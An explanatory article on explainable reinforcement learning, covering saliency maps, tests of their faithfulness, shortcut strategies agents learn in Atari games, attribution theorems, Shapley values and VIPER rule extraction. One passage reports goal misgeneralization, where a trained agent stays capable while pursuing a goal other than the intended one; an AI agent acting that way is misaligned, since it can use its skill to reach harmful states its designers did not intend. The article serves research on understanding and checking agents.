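# Extracting strategies from reinforcement-learning agents with explanation methods, and how far the results can be trusted

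## What it means to extract a strategy from a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such agents have outplayed people at Go, chess and poker, and AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft II, ranked in the top 0.2% of human players by August 2019. What an agent has learned is usually stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, and nobody can read a strategy directly from them. Explainable reinforcement learning is a young field that aims to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) started its systematic review at 2017 because little earlier work existed, and still collected 189 studies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

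If an agent has found a way of playing that no expert knows, a readable account of it might teach people something about the game as well as the program. This depends on several claims that are easy to confuse, and an account can read well even if any one of them is false.

### How an agent chooses

A simple example is a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, with a goal in cell 7. The agent can step one cell left or right. The state consists of the agent's position and the goal's position, and each step is an action. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns nothing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, or for giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

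A value function estimates that return. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, an agent that always heads straight for the goal has a value V of 1 in cell 6, 0.9 in cell 5 and 0.81 in cell 4. The function Q estimates the return from taking a given action in a state. In cell 4, stepping right has a Q of 0.81, and stepping left (then turning round) has a Q of about 0.66.

A game with two sides also needs an opponent, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, given only the rules. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For each board position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a number v that estimates the result of the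 game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each simulation in the search follows a path down a tree of possible moves, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the network and good values further down. The program then plays the most visited move, or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

Training pulls the network towards what the search found and towards how the game ended. With z for the actual result and π for the search's distribution over moves, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

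(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the forecast is further from the result. The second grows when the network gives little probability to moves the search favoured, and the last keeps the weights small.

Anyone explaining AlphaZero therefore has to say which part they are explaining. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search follows the sacrifice many moves deep and spends 80% of its visits there. Even a perfect account of the network's move probabilities would then wrongly suggest that AlphaZero is unlikely to play the sacrifice.

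### Moves, tactics, strategies and goals

A strategy is a pattern of choices that holds across many states, together with the conditions that trigger it. A single striking move, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is not a strategy. It becomes evidence of one only when someone can say in which other positions the program would make the same kind of move.

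A tactic also joins conditions to an action, but it is short and local. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write chess tactics as logical rules. Their rule for the fork is, roughly, to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two opposing pieces. They also measure a rule's coverage, the share of positions in which it applies. Their system learned its chess rules from 1,297 moves by human beginners, not from a trained agent, but the format would suit either.

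Describing longer patterns requires a notation for time. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses temporal logic, in which G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment". For example, the invented formula G(reinforcements arrive ⇒ F(retreat)) means that whenever enemy reinforcements arrive, the agent retreats at some later moment. Sequeira and colleagues grouped recordings of StarCraft II battles by similarity and searched for formulas that fit each group.

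A strategy is a way of pursuing a goal. Every chess agent plays to win, but agents can use different strategies to do so. An agent's goal can also differ from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish the intended objective (the reward used in training) from the behavioural objective (the reward the agent appears to pursue once conditions change).

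### One decision or the whole policy

The agent stepped right in cell 4 because 0.81 is more than 0.66. That is a good explanation of one decision, but it doesn't cover what the agent does elsewhere. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the entire policy. A strategy is closer to an entire policy than to a single action. Researchers often explain a handful of decisions and then guess the strategy behind them, and that guess needs separate evidence.

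Methods also differ in when the policy is made readable. Post-hoc methods explain an agent that has already been trained, for instance by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Other methods build the agent so that its policy is readable from the start, as a list of rules or a short program. Among the works on readable policies, Saulières counts 54 that learn such a policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. The rules in a directly learned policy are the ones that choose the agent's actions, but a surrogate only imitates the agent, so researchers have to show that its rules are also true of the agent.

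### Why watching is not enough

In the corridor example, suppose the goal was in cell 7 in every training episode. One observer concludes that the agent follows the rule "walk to the goal", and another concludes that it follows "walk right". Both rules prescribe a step to the right in every state that came up, so each step is equally probable under both. Even a million more episodes like these would not change the odds an observer initially gave the two rules.

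If the goal is now moved to cell 3 and the agent starts in cell 5, "walk to the goal" sends it left and "walk right" sends it to the far wall, so its first step shows which of the two rules fits. If the agent starts in cell 1 instead, both rules send it right, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal two steps later, before the observer can tell the rules apart. A test can distinguish two readings only in states where they prescribe different actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies the same condition to people, treating a moment as critical when a person's possible goals call for clearly different moves.

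Moving the goal does not rule out every alternative strategy. If the right-hand wall is blue, the agent may be following "walk to the blue wall", and the experimenter has to repaint the walls to find out. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar problem with an agent playing the video game CoinRun, and ran separate experiments to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

Goals raise the same difficulty as rules. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant changes no choice. The rest, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises because two different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment, and observing the agent in other environments can remove it. In their grid-world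 example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x, and an observer cannot tell whether the agent also values a second square, y. In a rearranged grid, with x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it does. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a small number of experiments, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. They concede that so much freedom is unrealistic, and their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which a trained network may not do.

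*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer without such experiments. It assumes a competent agent, one that knows the effects of its decisions in the training environment and picks the best decision by its own model of the world. In the paper's medical example, the agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies, then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. Two internal models fit all the training data equally well but lead to opposite choices for the new patients. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the data show only that the agent's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other is between −0.4 and +0.8. Behaviour therefore narrows the possibilities, and it tends to narrow them more when the new condition was common in training. In the corridor, the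 goal was always at the right end, so the record gives no evidence on the point the observers disagree about.

### From explanation to insight in five claims

Suppose a researcher studies a chess agent and reports that, when the opposing king has castled (moved behind its pawns on one side of the board), the agent's strategy is to advance the pawn on that edge of the board early. Anyone who says that people have gained an insight from the agent is making five claims, each of which can be false while the other four are true: the description is faithful to the agent, it holds beyond the cases examined, the strategy is sound, the strategy is new to experts, and people perform better because they received it.

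An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the agent decides. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausible, which means convincing to a human reader, and point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the chess network responds to the absence of a defending knight and not to castling at all. In practical play the knight has nearly always gone by the time the king has castled, so the report also predicts the agent's moves in new games. Its advice wins, is new to experts and helps readers improve, but the report is still a false account of how the agent decides.

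The usual measure of faithfulness, fidelity, may not catch the error. Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate picks the same action as the agent, and Bekkemoen finds that the literature does not clearly distinguish it from faithfulness. The surrogate "walk to the goal" has a fidelity of 100% on the training record of a corridor agent that only walks right. Simulatability, which measures how well a reader of the explanation can predict the agent's choices, has the same weakness if the test states resemble those in the training record.

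Generality fails if the researcher looked at only one opening and the agent does something else in every other opening. In the opening studied, the agent does respond to castling with the pawn advance, and the move is strong, unfamiliar and useful to the players who learn it. The report is accurate for those games but doesn't describe how the agent attacks castled kings in general.

A sound strategy works beyond the opponents and simulator it was learned with. Suppose the agent's self-play copies all defend badly against the pawn advance. The agent then follows the strategy reliably, no expert has proposed it, and people who read the report score better when the researcher tests them against those copies, but a different opponent refutes it at once. Checking that the explanation is faithful would not reveal this weakness, because an accurate description of a bad strategy is still a good explanation.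 *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates an explanation's accuracy from whether it contains a correct argument for solving the task.

The pawn advance is not novel if it appears in an old textbook that the researcher had not read. Agents rediscover known strategies fairly often. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered each of the 12 openings that people play most often. Players who had not read the textbook may still benefit from the report, but the agent has added nothing to what experts knew.

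The last claim is that the explanation causes its readers to improve. A strategy can be true of the agent, general, sound and new, and still not help people, for example because knowing when the pawn advance is safe takes more calculation than a person can manage at the board. Readers may also improve no more than a comparison group that practised on the same positions without the explanation, in which case the improvement came from the practice. Krishnan and colleagues define strategy learning partly by whether it measurably improves a player's performance, but leave the measurement to future work.

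### Who wants the strategies

Players need soundness and benefit, and top players also want novelty. A false account of the agent does them little harm if the advice wins games, but it is a bigger problem for scientists. Bekkemoen lists "new insight" among the reasons for explaining an AI system, meaning knowledge about the problem itself. Such knowledge has to be sound and new, and it has to hold beyond the examples in the paper. A scientist who claims that the network discovered the idea also needs faithfulness.

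The military took an early interest in this work. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched its programme on explainable AI in 2017, and the US Army's research laboratory sponsored an earlier review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) applies explainable reinforcement learning to air combat. For a planner who takes a manoeuvre from a simulated battle, soundness matters most, because real opponents and aircraft may differ from the simulated ones in exactly the respects that give the manoeuvre its advantage. Generality matters almost as much, since no future engagement will match the recorded ones.

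Safety researchers most want a correct description when an agent's strategy is bad or unintended, so the strategy doesn't need to be novel, beneficial or even good. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that stays capable while pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that breaks down, because it can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. To foresee that, a researcher needs a description that is faithful and still holds in situations the agent has never met.

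## Inferring strategy from what the agent looks at

An agent that plays a video game usually receives only the picture on the screen. A researcher may be able to work out its strategy by changing parts of the picture and seeing which changes affect what the agent does, and when. A saliency map scores each part of the input by its effect on the agent's output. Researchers normally lay the scores over the screen as patches of colour and describe the agent as "attending to" the bright ones, meaning only that its output is sensitive to those parts of the picture.

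### How to make a map

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. A perturbation map is made by altering part of the picture and running the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses perturbation because gradient maps of game-playing agents were hard to read, and because a gradient can point towards pictures that no game would show. The agents in the paper have two outputs, a policy and an estimate V of future reward.

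The difficulty with perturbation is to remove information without adding any. A grey square over the ball hides the ball, but it also puts a sharp-edged square on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues blur the picture instead. To score the pixel at position (i, j) in a frame I, they first make a blurred copy A(I) of the whole frame. They then build a mask M of numbers between 0 and 1, which is highest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels. The altered frame I′ mixes the two pictures, with ⊙ meaning multiplication pixel by pixel:

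I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M.

Near (i, j) the altered frame is blurred, and further away it is the same as the original. The network processes both versions, with all earlier frames left as they were. The score for the policy is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u stands for the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. The score for the value function is ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result to the size of the screen.

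Suppose an agent has two actions with logits of 2 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1 and 1.5. The score is ½ (1² + 1²) = 1, and the agent now prefers the other action. Now suppose blurring the points display changes the original logits to 3 and 1.5. The score is again 1, but the agent behaves as before because action probabilities depend only on the difference between logits. A bright patch therefore shows that the network's output is sensitive to that region, but not whether the region affects the choice of action, or in which direction.

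### What the first Atari maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of maps for agents that beat human baselines at three Atari games. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, their agent won more than 95% of the time against the game's built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary footage, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. In the maps, however, little besides the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached, and the ball itself was not bright. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic. In Space Invaders, they concluded from the maps that the agent targeted individual aliens instead of spraying shots at dense groups.

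In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it to bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that the value map was fairly dark until the far left of the wall lit up, and that region stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They had expected the site of the tunnel to be bright from early in the game. They describe the agent as entering and leaving a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

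They also tested the maps on a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents received random hints. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the hint pixels were bright in the maps of the agents that had learned to rely on them. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust after seeing plain video, and 58.1% after seeing the maps.

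The hint test is better evidence than the other interpretations because the researchers could check the maps against a known fact. It was also an easy case, because the hints were far from anything a competent player needs to see, so a bright spot on them was easy to interpret. No comparable check supported the accounts of Pong, Space Invaders and the Breakout tunnel.

### Which chess pieces matter to a move

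A general measure of sensitivity is especially unhelpful in chess, where removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. Earlier methods mark White's queen as important, even though it plays no part in the trap, because the position is so much worse without it.

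Their method removes one piece at a time and asks two things about the move â that the program chose. Specificity is the extent to which the removal hurts that move compared with the others. Puri and colleagues turn the Q-values into shares,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a),

and take the fall in the chosen move's share, Δp, when the piece disappears. Relevance is high when the removal leaves the other moves in the same proportions to one another. They measure the shift in those proportions with a standard distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and set K = 1/(1 + D). A piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either one is low.

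Suppose a program can choose between three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and plays the first, which has a share of 0.58. Removing the knight lowers the first value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the share falls to 0.16, K is 1 and the knight scores 0.59. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 3, so no share changes and the queen scores 0. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues (2018), which uses the raw fall in Q for the chosen move, would give the knight 2 and the queen 3.

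Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with the new maps. They did worse than with no map when they used maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues (40.8%) or Iyer's (24.6%). This is evidence that the new maps help people solve puzzles, but it has little bearing on faithfulness, because the program's move is normally the solution and a map of the pieces behind it gives away part of the answer. Most of the chess work also explained Stockfish 10, which searches with hand-written evaluation rules and did not learn by reinforcement, although the paper includes examples from learned Go and chess programs.

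Puri and colleagues list further limits. Their method cannot mark an empty square or an open file as important, since there is nothing to remove. Removing pieces can produce positions that could not arise in a game. The method also scores each piece separately, ignoring dependence between pieces, which they say may lead to incorrect maps.

### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined a pool of 90 papers and found 11 that drew conclusions about agents from saliency maps, making 46 separate claims. All 46 treated bright regions as a sign of the agent's focus, and 40 also used them to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further test. Annasamy and Sycara tested two of those three by changing the game. They suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside a familiar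 path, and the agent went past without eating it.

Many of the other claims are unfalsifiable. One is that "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". Nobody has said what the agent would do differently if it had understood the diver correctly, so no observation could count against the claim. Another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target. Atrey and colleagues suggest that people learn games by thinking in terms of objects and cause and effect, and so expect the bright regions of a saliency map to correspond to the same objects and relationships inside the network.

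"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes that researchers state their claims in a fixed form: if a set of concepts X is salient, the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. In Breakout, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to send the ball there. This claim can be tested, because if the agent recognises tunnels as such, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be just as bright on the saliency map.

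To test such consequences, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. Blurring, by contrast, changes the pixels but not the game's state, and it produces images the game would never draw. Their tool, Toybox, reimplements Atari games so that an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They then made gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by hiding one whole object at a time.

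In Breakout, the researchers shifted the wall of bricks and its tunnel sideways. On the map, the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They published these results as plots, without summary statistics. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, so it could not show that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel. However, the test measured only the map, not the agent's aim, so the agent may still have been able to hit a shifted tunnel.

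In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues guessed that the agent used the score to guide its route, since in a deterministic game the score indicates how far along the agent is. They changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, typically because the agent died early. However, the display's brightness in the saliency maps followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game.

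For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was 0.27 for the resets, 0.14 for random scores, 0.04 for a fixed score and 0.12 for the countdown. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four is statistically significant, but three are according to the p-values in their appendix. All four are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. For the blur maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02. The maps correctly showed that the score affects the agent's play, but their brightness barely indicated how much harm a particular change would do.

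In their last experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested the impression that enemies in Amidar grow brighter as they come closer, which would suggest that the agent has learned to spot nearby threats. They recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then deliberately moved enemies closer and further away. If nearness makes an enemy brighter, the correlation between distance and brightness should be negative.

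| Enemy | Object map, as observed | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, as observed | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit its p-value of 0.35.)

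In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near, so Atrey and colleagues go too far when they summarise these results as no correlation. But the pattern almost disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves, and only enemy 1 still showed a small, statistically significant effect. Something else that varied with distance during normal play probably produced most of the pattern. Someone watching the videos would have noticed a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

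### Maps of randomised networks

A more basic requirement is that a map depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this in image classifiers by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and seeing whether the map changes. They found that some methods still produced similar maps, which therefore cannot be faithful to what the network learned.

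Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to agents for Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five perturbation methods, including those of Greydanus and Puri. They randomised the output layer first. This layer turns the network's internal features into a value for each action, so scrambling it should change any map that explains the agent's choice. The maps from Greydanus's blur method changed much less than those from a similar method that covers patches instead. To find the cause, they tried replacing the blur with black and counting only the effect on the chosen action, and they proposed a fix.

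Passing this check shows only that a method is not plainly broken. To measure fidelity more directly, Huber and colleagues began with a fully obscured screen and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest in the saliency map. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The methods ranked quite differently depending on whether the researchers measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action over the others. A map that explains why the agent rates its position highly can therefore fail to explain why it chose a particular move.

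Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same agent. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compares gradient methods on a Breakout agent. In the policy maps, one method highlights both ball and paddle, another strongly highlights only the ball, and a third gives values too small to see without magnification. Someone who saw only one of these maps could infer a different strategy depending on which method produced it. Tests of the maps' fidelity have similar problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results of tests that alter the image are sensitive to the size of the altered patches and to what replaces them.

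### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Even a map that marks the right objects can suggest the wrong strategy. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this in Pong, as they describe in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built agents that receive a list of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong showed that the agent based its decision mainly on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a short delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can use the paddle to find the ball.

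Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary neural-network agents, which have no readable tree. These agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The researchers also tested a version in which the opponent is visible but stands still after returning the ball. They took the two results together as strong reason to doubt the maps.

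The test with an invisible opponent is inconclusive on its own, because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training, and a network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to tracking the ball. The motionless opponent is a better test because every object is still on the screen and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken. The evidence is more direct for the readable agents. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, those agents played well both in the normal game and against an invisible opponent, so Pong doesn't require the shortcut.

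*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. In a custom version of Pong, agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball appeared to find a significantly better policy than agents trained against one that tracked it only part of the time. The paper attributed this to the first group using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position.

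The maps that exposed the hint pixels did not expose this shortcut because a good Pong player might also watch the opponent. A bright patch on an irrelevant object is a warning, but when the object is relevant, the map does not show what the agent uses it for.

Shortcuts appear to be common. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier, for instance by stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road. They compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. The people, who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, scored higher on 13 of the altered games. IMPALA, which coped best of the ordinary neural-network agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. The drop shows that success in the original game is weak evidence that an agent uses the strategy a person would assume, though it doesn't identify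 the cue the agent relied on. Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts explicitly.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Some saliency methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, divide a model's output among its input features so that the parts add up. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such scores. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores Φ for all features sum to the difference between the model's output f for the example x and its average output over a set of baseline examples X:

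Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

A score that satisfies completeness does not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, and the model's output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 1, the difference between the two outputs. The score is the same whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising, or climbs to 2 halfway and is falling by the time it reaches the example.

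Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many features. They show that no rule for interpreting complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model behaves near an example. Their result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example, with some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the same local behaviour with many different shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular network, and they are reliable for a linear model.

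The theorem doesn't apply directly to the maps of Greydanus or Puri, because their scores don't sum to any particular quantity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related result for much simpler models, where one group of correlated features is enough to make attribution fail, and proposes scoring groups of features together. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. Atrey and Delfosse did something close to this with game-playing agents when they changed the game.

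### Shapley values as a repair

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that stand in for each other. If either of two guards is enough to protect a king, removing one of them changes nothing, and both appear unimportant. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, address this by considering every combination. Let v(C) be the result when only the features in a set C are known. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

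φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

summed over every set C that leaves i out. This is the average difference that revealing i makes, over all the orders in which one could reveal the features.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents were incorrect or incomplete, and offer a framework called SVERL. An important choice in the framework is v, the quantity to be divided among the features. It can be the probability of an action, the agent's prediction of future reward, or the reward the agent actually earns, which they say others had overlooked. A feature can affect one of these without affecting another. For example, a feature that decides which of two equally good moves an agent makes affects its behaviour but not its reward.

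The framework also has to define what it means for the agent not to know a feature, and the Pong example shows how much this definition can change the Shapley values. Suppose an agent watches only the opponent's paddle, and moves up with probability 0.9 when it can see the paddle and 0.5 when it can't. One option is to fill in a hidden feature with whatever usually accompanies the visible ones. The paddle's position can then be inferred from the ball's, so v is 0.9 for either object alone and 0.9 for both. Each object receives a Shapley value of 0.2, which gives the ball half the credit although the agent never uses it. The other option is to fill in the hidden feature independently of the visible ones. The paddle then correctly receives 0.4 and the ball 0, but the calculation relies on screens with combinations of ball and paddle positions that would never occur in the game.

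SVERL takes its probabilities from how often the agent visits each state, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). This keeps the explanation close to situations the agent encounters. But in Pong, the paddle and ball move together in those situations, so researchers still need to test the agent when they move separately.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation, since a chessboard's 64 squares have about 18 billion billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate the values instead of computing each one from scratch, and adapts the technique to agents that are still learning. That makes SVERL more practical, though the approximation can introduce errors.

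### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration, as a way to find hypotheses that an experiment can then test. In early work on Atari games, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of a weak Ms Pac-Man agent did not highlight the ghosts, which the agent kept running into. This led them to inspect the game's rewards, where they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The maps did not prove that the reward was at fault, but anyone could confirm what the reward was. Maps are also easy to produce, since a perturbation method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas intervening on a network's internal activations requires access to the network itself.

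More recent work tries to make this exploration less subjective. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency on agents as mainly exploratory, and proposes measuring how an agent's attention shifts during training. Measurements from many episodes are harder to cherry-pick than a few striking frames. Other researchers pair saliency maps with selected episodes, so that readers see more than isolated decisions. *Attention Trajectories* also cites a 2021 finding that the saliency maps of Atari agents gradually came to resemble human gaze patterns as the agents improved. This resemblance doesn't establish that the agents had learned to play as people do, because the Pong agents' maps also highlighted all the right places.

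## Rewriting the agent as rules a person can read

A saliency map may show that a Pong agent's output depends on the ball, but not how the agent responds to it. A rule such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up" describes the response, and anyone can check it against new frames. To get rules from a neural network, researchers record the agent's decisions in many states, train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to make the same decisions, and read the strategy from the surrogate.

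The most common surrogate is a decision tree. Each branching point tests one feature of the state, such as whether the ball is more than five pixels above the paddle. The test results determine the path down the tree to a leaf, which gives an action. Each path from top to bottom is a rule, and the whole tree is a policy that can play the game in the agent's place.

### Training a tree on the states it reaches

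The obvious procedure is to fit a tree to a recording of the agent playing, but the recording has few examples of states the agent usually avoids. A good Pong agent, for instance, rarely lets its paddle get far from the ball. If the tree lets the paddle fall slightly behind, it soon reaches states where it had few examples to learn from, so it often moves wrongly and falls further behind. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the agent would have done in each state the tree reached.

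Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an extension of DAgger, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Alicioglu and Sun (2024), in *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular way to extract rules from a policy. In the first round, the agent plays several games, and VIPER stores each state with the action the agent took. It then fits a tree to a weighted sample of these records. In the second round, the tree plays, and the agent labels each state the tree reached with the action the agent would take there. VIPER adds these records to the store and fits a new tree. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that did best in validation.

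The weights are VIPER's main addition. DAgger treats every wrong action as equally bad, but the agent's own value function shows that some mistakes cost far more than others. VIPER samples each state s in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

which is the difference between the return the agent expects and the return after the worst available action. In the corridor from the first section, a wrong step in cell 4 only causes a delay, and the weight is 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15. Now suppose cell 1 is a pit that ends the episode with no reward. In cell 2, the agent expects 0.66 and a step left earns 0, so the weight is 0.66. If the two cells come up equally often, cell 2 will appear in the sample about four times as often as cell 4, and the tree is more likely to get it right. The weight depends only on the worst action, however, so VIPER also puts effort into states where the tree's likely mistake is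 harmless and some other action would be a disaster.

Bastani and colleagues give an example of how judging an imitator by how often it differs from the agent can mislead. An episode lasts T steps, and the agent earns T points. One imitator differs from the agent in a share of steps proportional to 1/T, yet earns nothing. Another differs in a roughly constant share of steps, regardless of episode length, and earns T − α, where α is less than 1. With 300 steps, the second imitator earns more than 299 of the 300 points, but someone choosing the imitator that agrees with the agent more often would pick the first.

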